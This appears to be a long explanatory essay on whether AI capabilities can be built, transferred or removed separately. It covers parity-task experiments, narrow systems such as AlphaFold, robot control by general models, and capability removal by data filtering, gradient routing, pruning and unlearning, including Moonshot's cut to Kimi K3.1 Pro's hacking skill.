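People also often fail to carry an idea from one subject to another. In a well-known experiment, participants read about a general who split his army so that it could reach a fortress by several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim weak rays at the tumour from several directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it. In another version, the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, and everyone found the answer.

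Kilov concludes that general intelligence could be an "archipelago of experts", a large collection of separate skills with little in common. If such a collection is enough for general intelligence in people, it should be enough in machines, and engineers could build the skills one at a time.

The evidence supports the claim that finished skills are separate better than the claim that they can be built separately. A radiologist's skill at spotting tumours may not help them find Waldo, but they learned to read X-rays, drive and cook with the same brain. Human skills can therefore be separate even though one general learner acquired them all. A machine assembled from separate experts would also need a way to build a new expert when it faced an unfamiliar task.

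### Why AI profiles are uneven

An uneven profile proves separate existence, but whether engineers could build the strong abilities alone depends on what made the profile uneven.

Sometimes an AI system lacks a capability entirely. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed scored zero for vision and hearing because it could not process images or sound. It could still read, write and answer questions, which is evidence that capabilities can be built separately. But it learned from text written by people who could see and hear, so it had second-hand access to much of what those senses provide.

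Language models don't permanently learn from new tasks, which Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, names as a major source of jaggedness. Developers work around this by letting a model reread long records of earlier work or search for facts it recalls badly. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another.

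GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. It did its long-term learning during training, after which its network stayed fixed, so these scores don't show that mathematical ability can develop without long-term learning. Similarly, the stroke patients who kept their arithmetic after losing grammar may have needed grammar to learn arithmetic in the first place.

Mollick also describes how companies remove weaknesses one at a time. Models improved rapidly at mathematics once it became an obvious barrier. Better image generation suddenly made AI much more useful for slides, because models could already plan and summarise the content. These examples support the view that developers can add or improve an ability separately, at least when a general model already has the others.

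A broader explanation is that AI improves fastest where data and tests are plentiful, as Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. Text records what people concluded but seldom how they noticed a mistake, changed their approach or judged what someone else was feeling. A model trained on text may therefore learn these abilities poorly.

Researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to write an app for practising chess positions with checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for the board and pieces, but they often included impossible positions. A chess library already in the program could have caught the error. The researchers blame the models' poor monitoring of their own work. A person with far less programming skill might have monitored theirs better.

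Their analysis of longer tasks supports the same conclusion. If every step of a long task carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time would be about 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and about 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. People may have a lower ratio because they recover from mistakes. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the task length that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio barely changed. The human ratio is estimated from a single set of attempts, so the size of the gap is approximate.

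Mineault and colleagues also sorted 37 benchmarks from three model launches and found that few tested abilities such as mental flexibility or understanding other people. That fits their explanation but can't confirm it, since these abilities may be hard to build for some other reason, and developers may avoid testing them because they are hard to build. To test the explanation directly, they propose collecting about 500 hours of data on how people think, including eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity, and seeing whether training on it fills the gaps in models' abilities. If it did, and other scores stayed the same, that would be good evidence that developers can add these abilities separately.

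Rewards may matter as well as data. A computer can check the results of equations and programming tasks, as it can with chess games, so a model can practise them without a person marking each attempt. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable answers may make models more jagged, and that more or different text in the original training may make them smoother, but they tested neither idea.

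If they are right about checkable answers, developers can raise mathematics or coding well above a model's other abilities, which is a fairly strong form of separate improvement. But this wouldn't show that developers could start with those abilities. The models that benefit from practice on checkable problems have already learned from a vast range of text, and a model has to produce some correct answers before a reward can reinforce them.

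## When does a narrow skill need broad training?

Language models that are good at mathematics learned from all kinds of text before they practised mathematics. Developers may train them this way only for convenience, or it may be impossible to reach the same standard by training on mathematics alone. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built a task simple enough to show how training on a skill alone can fail.

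### A skill that networks could not learn alone

Each input in the task is a row of 0s and 1s. The first few digits are switches, and each switch selects a different group of the remaining digits. The network must output 1 if the selected digits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 if they contain an even number. Its training data includes only inputs and correct answers, not which digits belong to which group.

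As an example, take three switches and nine other digits in groups of three, 101, 100 and 111:

| Switches on | Digits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 111 | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 101 100 111 | 6 | 0 |

The last row is the composite task. A network that can already do the three simple tasks can take a shortcut by checking whether their answers (0, 1 and 1) contain an odd number of 1s. They contain two, so the composite answer is 0.

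The main experiment used four switches and 64 other digits. Each group had four digits, so the composite task depended on 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, most in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though only a fifth of the examples in the mixture were of that task.

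The composite task is hard to learn directly because finding only some of the digits doesn't improve a network's accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still gets only half its answers right, since the missing digit can flip the answer. A simple task's digits are much easier to find. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose its four digits from 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, although networks don't try the choices one by one.

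Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks work out the simple answers in one layer and combine them in the next. In support of this, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 out of 40, against 19). But networks with one hidden layer also benefited from the simple tasks, so reuse in a later layer can't be the whole explanation.

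Training on the composite task alone failed, but the skill can still exist on its own. A programmer who knew the groups could write a one-line program that did the composite task and nothing else. The training that worked was only modestly broad, since it added four tasks that were all parts of the fifth. The experiment therefore shows that learning a skill can require training on its parts, which is a much weaker claim than that it requires training on everything.

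Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. Many real skills allow partial success. A translation with one wrong word is nearly right, so a learner can improve a little at a time. They give the self-driving car as a counterexample, because it doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

### Does practice at mathematics improve anything else?

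If mathematics shares parts with other skills, practising it should improve them too. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking Barriers* by training three identical copies of a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. One copy practised mathematics, one programming, and one a range of other subjects, with 40,000 problems each. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

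Practice in either mathematics or programming improved performance in the other, but did little for law, finance or medicine. The third copy got better at mathematics and programming, but its gains carried over poorly among law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues think practice transfers between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning, and both mathematics and programming proceed by exact steps in a strict notation.

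They also tested 18 published models that had been through similar training. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects each model had practised and fell by 3.2 points in the others. So after the original training, developers can improve a model's mathematics and programming together without improving its legal reasoning, which sometimes gets worse.

The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the other received a reward for each correct answer (reinforcement learning). The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

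| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation more than halved the scores in the last column, which covers abilities such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. Imitation seems to have changed how the model writes in general. When asked for an email resigning from a job, the copy trained by imitation departed from the original model's preferred wording in 158 places, often by adding words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", compared with 14 places for the other copy.

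The gains in other reasoning were less broad than they look, because much of the improvement came from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both copies scored over 65. On the other three tests, the average rose from 36.6 to only 37.5 after imitation, but to 46.2 after reinforcement. The original model had also not been trained to answer questions, so both copies may have gained partly by learning to give answers in the expected form.

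Later studies have weakened the idea that reinforcement carries over to other tasks and imitation doesn't. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that imitation can match or beat reinforcement when the data is suitable. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), scores in other subjects fell and then recovered as training continued, so a short experiment could miss the benefit. Strong models learned useful habits, such as correcting a false start, even from a toy arithmetic game, while weaker models copied only the wordiness. The same training made the models less safe. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also lists a strong starting model among the things that help imitation carry over.

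A model may be able to improve at mathematics without practising on mathematics problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes models that practised on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring their replies. They improved at mathematics and programming nearly as much as models that had practised mathematics. As with training on games, the practice probably made the models use abilities from their original training more reliably.

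So changes to the original training are better evidence about what a skill needs. Developers usually include a lot of code in it, and *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which adding code improved reasoning. But in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), more code improved performance on arithmetic and tasks with highly structured answers, and harmed performance on tasks that depend on knowledge of language or the world, the latter even when the amount of ordinary text stayed the same. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that models trained on more code did worse on physical common sense and better on social reasoning, though it compared only three proportions of code.

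These results suggest that code is a little like the simple parity tasks, in that it teaches a model components that some kinds of reasoning can reuse. A model trained without code would probably be worse at some reasoning as well as at programming. But the models in these studies all learned from ordinary text too, so the results don't show how good a model could become at mathematics if it were trained on mathematics alone.

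### Proteins and weather

Some narrow systems outside games learned without any broad training. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does, and working it out in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. At an international contest in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

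AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known protein structures and large databases of amino-acid sequences. It didn't need training on biology textbooks, and it can't explain what a protein is or plan an experiment. Predicting the shapes of single proteins as accurately as AlphaFold 2 does therefore doesn't require a general mind. Discovering a drug is a different capability, because it also involves choosing a target, designing trials and deciding what to do when the results are confusing.

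Biologists had spent decades and a great deal of money collecting those structures. The designers also used biologists' knowledge of evolution. When two parts of a protein touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species shows which parts are close together. As with Deep Blue, people with general abilities had already done part of the work.

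DeepMind's weather system GraphCast (2023) is another example. It learned from about four decades of weather records, and its forecasts were more accurate than those of Europe's leading conventional system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. Weather has far more variables than chess, and nobody can observe all of them, but the same physics applies every day and each forecast soon proves right or wrong.

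### How general models overtook specialists in mathematics

In mathematics, narrow systems led for a while. AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for school pupils. It combined a program that deduces geometric facts with a small language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw. The language model learned from 100 million computer-generated examples and no human proofs. AlphaGeometry was fully narrow and covered only one branch of school mathematics.

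That July, AlphaGeometry 2 and a second DeepMind system, AlphaProof, together scored 28 out of 42 on the year's olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it was trained with a method based on AlphaZero's. It was less narrow than AlphaZero, though, because it started from a language model. People also had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them.

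A year later, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. Google's model had received extra training in mathematics.

By 2026 general models were contributing to research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. The model is general-purpose, since it also operates computers, writes software and does office work.

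General models may have taken the lead for at least two reasons. Research mathematics may need breadth, because a proof can depend on an idea from a distant field or a remark in an old paper. Or the general models may have won because companies spent far more on them. A company that can sell one model to programmers, lawyers and mathematicians has little reason to spend the same amount on a model for mathematicians alone. The contest results can't separate these explanations, because the general and specialised systems did not have equal resources.

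Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model's ability is a large collection of separate routines, engineers should in principle be able to build only the routines that mathematics uses. If it comes from one method that the model applies to everything, a narrow system of equal strength may be very hard to build. These possibilities resemble Epoch AI's contingent and deep worlds, but they concern what happens inside a single model, while Epoch AI's concern why the scores of many models rise together.

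### Robots and the limits of general models

General models have also begun to compete with specialised systems in robotics, with more mixed results. Most of these specialised systems were never very narrow. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google built RT-2 in 2023 by taking a general model that could read text and images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Many later robot models also start from a general one.

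As recently as July 2026, general models without such training were poor at controlling robots' movements. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several of these models steer a robot arm directly in simulated kitchens, and the best completed 5.5 percent of the tasks. None could get a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up.

Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did much better. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 40 specialised robot models on 42 simulated tasks. Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of its attempts, the best specialist in 19.3 percent, and GPT-5.5, an older general model, in 0.9 percent. Astra and the specialists succeeded at different tasks, as these four show.

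| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Match an opponent's tile in mahjong | 0% | 90% |

In the mahjong task, Astra could identify the right tile but never completed the physical task, while the best specialists could handle the tile but couldn't solve the equation. This is a double dissociation between understanding a task and carrying it out precisely, at least at the standards these systems reached. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Astra received a written description of each task and the specialists did not.

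*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Nearly every model failed to load a dishwasher, with five dishes reaching the rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

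A robot that walks under a language model's direction may still rely on a narrow system for balance. In the humanoid tests in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 tasks, but pretrained controllers coordinated the body. One reason for this arrangement is that Astra is slow. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The researchers had to pause the simulated physics during each call, whereas a real robot would have fallen over during the wait.

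A general model combined with a specialised one can outperform the general model alone. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra did substantially better when a specialised model proposed movements and Astra reviewed them before execution, though the extra checking was expensive. *VICTR* (2026) finds that Astra plans well but that specialised models are still better at physical execution. Researchers disagree about how long that advantage will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student in Zurich, told Williams that one large model could handle both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, thought Astra was too slow to take over.

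The newest models may owe some of their robot skill to special training. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks robot-control systems in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), and general language models hold the top two places. Among 21 language models, those that coded better usually controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which on Playground's scale multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground believes that developers are now training their models specifically for robots, but it can't confirm this from public results. If it is right, developers have raised one skill well above the rest in models that were already general.

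### Conditions that favour narrow construction

Across these cases, narrow systems did best when the task had a closed domain, ample data, easily checked results and few prerequisite skills. A domain is closed if nothing outside a known set of facts affects the answer, as in chess. The table applies the four conditions to the cases, and some of its entries are rough judgements.

| Capability | Closed domain | Ample data | Cheap test | Few prerequisites | What has worked best |
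|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes, from self-play | Yes | Yes | Narrow systems |
| Olympiad geometry in early 2024 | Yes | Yes, computer-generated | Yes | Yes | A narrow system |
| Protein structure | Mostly | Yes, after decades of work | Yes | Yes | A narrow system |
| Weather forecasting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow systems |
| Composite parity | Yes | Unlimited | Yes | No | Training that includes the parts |
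| Research mathematics | Partly | Limited | Yes, for formal proofs | No | General models |
| Household robotics | No | No | Often slow | No | General models, often with narrow controllers |

A closed domain helps but isn't essential. Weather forecasting and driving are both open domains, but ample data can make up for that if it covers most of the situations the system will encounter.

Data and tests that are easy to run also help general models, as in mathematics, so they don't by themselves favour a specialist. The tests must also be reliable. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found smaller gains from reinforcement learning in programming than in mathematics, and suggests this is partly because a faulty program can pass a short list of tests.

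The choice between narrow and broad training depends most on prerequisites. The composite parity task has a closed domain, unlimited data and an instant, perfect test, yet all 40 networks trained only on it failed. Engineers can sometimes supply a missing prerequisite, as AlphaGeometry's designers did with the program that deduces geometric facts. But nobody knows how to write down most of what a household robot would need, such as how wet laundry hangs from a hand or where a family would expect to find the cups.

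A skill's prerequisites are hard to count in advance, and their number depends on the method. Hofstadter expected champion-level chess to require general intelligence, but search needed far less. So when a capability seems to need broad training, that conclusion holds only for the methods engineers have tried. Researchers can test a suspected prerequisite by leaving it out of the training, as Michaud and colleagues did with the simple parities. This takes little compute for a tiny network, but each such test on a leading language model would mean repeating most of the original training.

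## Can one capability be left out of a general model?

Even if developers can't build a skill on its own, they may still be able to build a general model that lacks it. Most research on this kind of separation aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of otherwise useful models. Researchers have tried three approaches, each based on a different assumption about where skills come from or how networks store them.

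- **Withholding data.** Developers remove text about a subject before training. This assumes that a filter can recognise the text that teaches the skill, and that the model won't work out the skill from the text that remains.
- **Confining the skill.** During training, developers let examples of the unwanted skill change only a marked part of the network, then delete that part. This assumes that a network can keep a skill in one place if training forces it to.
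- **Deleting the skill afterwards.** Developers train the model on everything, then remove neurons (pruning) or train it further to disrupt the skill (unlearning). This assumes that the finished network stores the skill separately enough for developers to remove it without damaging others.

### Pruning a network whose skills share neurons

Deleting a skill after training is the most convenient approach because it works on models that already exist. Michaud and colleagues tested its assumption with a variant of their parity task that had six switches, each selecting three of 18 other digits. The networks learned one composite task covering the first three groups and another covering the last three. The two tasks had no digits in common, so a network could have used different neurons for each.

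The neurons in the trained networks were densely connected, with no obvious structure. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so it does not favor networks that keep their tasks separate.

To prune a network, the researchers switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much this changed the error on the first composite task. They then deleted neurons, starting with those that mattered least. Accuracy soon fell, but another 1,000 steps of training on the task could restore it. That was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so some of what the network had learned about it must have survived the pruning.

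A little retraining also often restored some of the network's ability to do the second task, which they were trying to remove, even when they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the first. The result varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values, and in some of them, pruning for one task did destroy the other.

A penalty during extra training made the separation cleaner. The researchers trained the network further on the first task while charging it for the size of each neuron's connections:

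penalty = λ Σ √(Σ θ²)

The inner sum covers the weights θ of one neuron, the outer sum covers all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with two weights of 3 and 4 has size 5, so it adds 5λ to the penalty. Reducing a neuron's size by 1 lowers the penalty by λ whether the size falls from 5 to 4 or from 1 to 0, so training keeps shrinking a useless neuron until almost nothing is left. If the penalty used squared sizes, those two reductions would lower it by 9λ and λ, and useless neurons would tend to keep small weights.

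After 10,000 steps with the penalty, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the first task, and retraining no longer restored the second. Ordinary training had therefore entangled the tasks unnecessarily. But these tasks used different digits, and no penalty could fully separate two skills that need the same steps. The method also keeps one skill and discards the rest, so it is closer to extracting a narrow system from a general one than to leaving out a single skill.

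Michaud and colleagues also tried to turn Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters, into a smaller model specialised in the programming language Python. They pruned it, deleting some of its neurons, and then retrained it on Python programs. For comparison, they trained small new networks on the same kind of text, either directly or by distillation, in which the new network learns to imitate a larger model's predictions. For a given final size and amount of Python text, the pruned models predicted Python best. Pruning also gave the best results on a simpler task, recognising handwritten even digits.

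The comparison leaves out the vast amount of text originally used to train Llama. It shows that pruning is an efficient way to get a specialist from an existing general model, but not that building one from scratch takes few resources.

Another result suggests that Llama doesn't store its Python skill in a distinct set of neurons. After retraining, models that had lost random neurons did about as well on Python as models that had lost the neurons that seemed least important for it. If Llama had such a set, random deletion would have destroyed part of it and should have done more harm. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance might still reveal one that this method missed. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show how much law or cookery the models had lost.

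### Withholding medicine from the training data

If skills are hard to separate in a trained network, it may be easier to prevent a skill from forming than to remove it afterwards. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text with the medical content removed. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted the models to remain good at biology, which is closely related.

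They compared a filter that removed whole documents about medicine with one that worked on single tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Filtering whole documents is imprecise because text that teaches a capability can appear in documents about something else. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short quotations in English documents. A document filter has to either let such fragments through or discard the harmless text around them.

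The token filter was a small network that classified each token using the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. One version of the method kept medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a blank marker.

The largest models trained with the token filter scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their open-ended answers to ordinary health questions scored at most a tenth as high for correctness as those of an unfiltered model. One answer included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not noticeably change.

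The filters had more effect on larger models. To predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with blank markers, an unfiltered model would need one seven-thousandth of the computing power. To match the largest model trained with document filtering, it would need about a thirtieth. The models in the study covered a much smaller range of computing power than 7,000 to 1, so that figure probably comes from extending a trend below the smallest model, but the gap between the two filters is so large that the exact number matters little.

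### Withholding knowledge of biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld text related to biological threats from larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9 percent of all documents. The filtered models were then trained on the same total amount of text as an unfiltered one. A more selective version, which used a second program to recheck some of the flagged documents, added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. Withholding data is therefore practical, at least for a developer who already plans to train a model.

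The researchers measured the loss with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to such threats but harmless in itself. The test could overstate a model's knowledge, because always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent, far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

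On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and subjects outside biology, but they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

### Confining a skill during training

Filters make mistakes, and they throw away text that might have taught the model something useful. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the text and controlling which parts of the network learn from it. In ordinary training, any example can change any of the network's weights, but gradient routing lets developers choose which weights each example can change. For instance, they could let medical text change only one block of neurons, let all other text change the rest, and delete that block after training.

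Cloud and colleagues found that deleting a marked region in this way robustly removes a capability. They also found that a skill becomes concentrated in its region even when developers label only a limited part of the relevant data. A likely reason is that once a region handles medicine well, unlabelled medical sentences activate it too, so training builds less medical knowledge elsewhere in the network. If this works in large models, gradient routing could tolerate labelling mistakes that would let knowledge through a filter.

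It would still be hard to separate two skills that share a step. If the network learns the shared step inside the block, deleting the block harms the wanted skill. If it learns the step elsewhere, part of the unwanted skill survives. Withholding data has the same problem, because text that teaches the wanted skill will also teach the shared step.

### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

A model that answers medical questions badly may never have learned medicine, or it may have learned it but fail to use it. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, which changes the models' behaviour but leaves their knowledge in place. Unlearning methods are meant to remove the knowledge itself. One of them, RMU, trains the model until its internal activity on unwanted text is close to random, while its activity on other text stays the same. Another, circuit breaking, trains the model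 until its internal activity on unwanted text no longer resembles the original.

These methods can look better than filtering on ordinary tests. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking lowered scores on the multiple-choice test more than filtering did. In Rathi and Radford's study, models treated with RMU were much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models.

The difference between circuit breaking and filtering appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on general Wikipedia articles. The models with circuit breaking soon began to answer the biology questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. Since the same articles taught the filtered models nothing about the subject, the other models must have kept the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. Filtering had largely prevented the models from learning it.

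Rathi and Radford trained each model further on medical text and measured how much of it the model needed to match an unfiltered one. The table gives the amounts for the largest models, with RMU set to 1.

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Removing medical documents | 1.5 |
| Leaving medical tokens visible but not learning to predict them | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens with a blank marker | 13 |

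How badly a model does at first doesn't reliably show how much it has lost. The advantage of filtering over RMU also grew with model size. But every model could eventually relearn medicine, because filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to acquire it.

Even a model that has learned no medicine can recognise the subject. When trained to refuse health questions, models that had seen blank markers refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, and they still answered ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think these models had learned to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text, which takes no medical knowledge. Filtered models also had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, which supports this explanation.

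### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hacking test

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a similar comparison on a far larger model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the company's earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more training. K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model.

As this later training grew, the model became steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general data and to security tasks among the problems the model practised. Moonshot removed both because it planned to let anyone download the model. It kept the general coding tasks, as Baptista (2026) also notes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

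Moonshot then tested both versions on its own set of tasks, which involve finding and exploiting real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |

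The later training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it. Training without the material therefore produced about five-sixths of the improvement. That fraction slightly understates the effect of the cuts, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to differ. The cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released model was still strong at general coding. It scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent.

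The obvious explanation is that the model rebuilt much of the skill from general ability. To exploit a flaw or fix an ordinary bug, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do in odd circumstances, try an idea and revise it when it fails. If this explanation is right, hacking and programming share so many steps that no filter could remove most of a model's hacking ability without harming its programming.

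But K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and the cuts applied only to later training. The extra coding practice may have helped the model use security knowledge it already had. The filter may also have missed some security material. If either explanation is right, a stricter filter applied to all of training might work much better.

Moonshot's comparison can't show how much each explanation contributes. A clearer test would be to withhold security material from the start of training and then give the model the same coding practice. If the score still reached about 80 percent, and checks showed that the filter had missed little of that material, general ability would be the best explanation.

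### Missing facts and missing skills

Models trained without medical material scored at chance on medical exams, while withholding security material barely lowered a hacking score. The medical exams test facts that nobody can deduce from general principles, such as the name of a drug or the usual symptoms of a disease, so a model that was never trained on them can only guess. In Moonshot's hacking test, according to Maier, the model receives the program's source code and a short hint. These supply much of the information it needs, and it can work out a good deal of the rest.

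O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well on the subject removed from their training data when given a passage containing the answer to each question. These models lacked the facts but could still read, compare and draw conclusions. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore have a capability that its network alone lacks. Circuit-broken models tended to fail even when given the passage, so suppressing knowledge can also block the use of supplied facts, which filtering doesn't do. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods, though the combination did not withstand every attempt to undo it.

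Facts are also easier for a filter to find. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which tend to use distinctive words. Examples of following an argument or correcting a mistake appear in text on every subject, so a filter that removed them all would leave little to train on.

Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies too. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models that other researchers trained on data without toxic and harmful text. After safety training, some of those models were easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a tendency requires no precise knowledge, as when a model insults someone using only everyday words.

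Many capabilities combine facts with general skills, so a filter may remove one and leave the other. A model without medical knowledge might still weigh evidence about a patient well if given a textbook. How fully developers can leave out such a capability depends on how rare the missing facts are and whether the model can look them up or work them out.

The last possibility may matter more as models improve, because a stronger model might infer a missing fact from hints that a weaker one would overlook. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better on larger models, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they measured how well fairly small models predicted medical text, which is weak evidence of what a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro could infer.

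## Can scientific ability be separated from general planning and the pursuit of goals?

Kimi K3.1 Pro may have rebuilt much of its hacking skill from general programming ability. Some researchers expect a similar but larger effect in science. They think whatever makes a mind good at discovery would also make it good at running a company or winning an election. Others think engineers could build a brilliant research tool that could do neither. Deep Blue showed that chess skill can be built separately, but no machine has yet settled the question for science.

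### Why research is harder to isolate than chess

A chess program picks from a list of legal moves, and the rules settle whether it has won. Nobody can list everything a scientist could try, and it may take years to learn whether a given attempt was useful. Suppose a chemist wants to know why a new battery wears out, and suspects either heat or damp. The table shows the results to expect from three experiments under each explanation.

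| Where the battery runs | If heat is the cause | If damp is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, damp room | Wears out | Wears out |
| Hot, dry room | Wears out | Lasts |
| Cool, dry room | Lasts | Lasts |

Of these three, only the hot, dry room can show which explanation is right. To choose it, the chemist has to think of possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and pick the one with the most useful result. A shopkeeper deciding where to open a second branch does much the same.

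Scientific tasks differ in how much they require general planning and the pursuit of goals. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without choosing any experiments. Proving a theorem takes planning, but only within mathematics. Leading a research programme takes years of planning that involves money, equipment and other people.

Planning also differs from pursuing goals. Planning means finding actions that lead to a chosen result, and pursuing a goal also involves carrying out the plan and changing it when it fails. A system might plan very well but only when asked, so an AI that never pursues its own goals could still have every ability it would need to pursue them.

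### The view that these abilities come together

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both AI safety researchers, debated the question in a series of online chats in September 2021. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks making powerful AI safe is extremely difficult. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he thought AI might become very good at research before it became good at pursuing large goals in the world.

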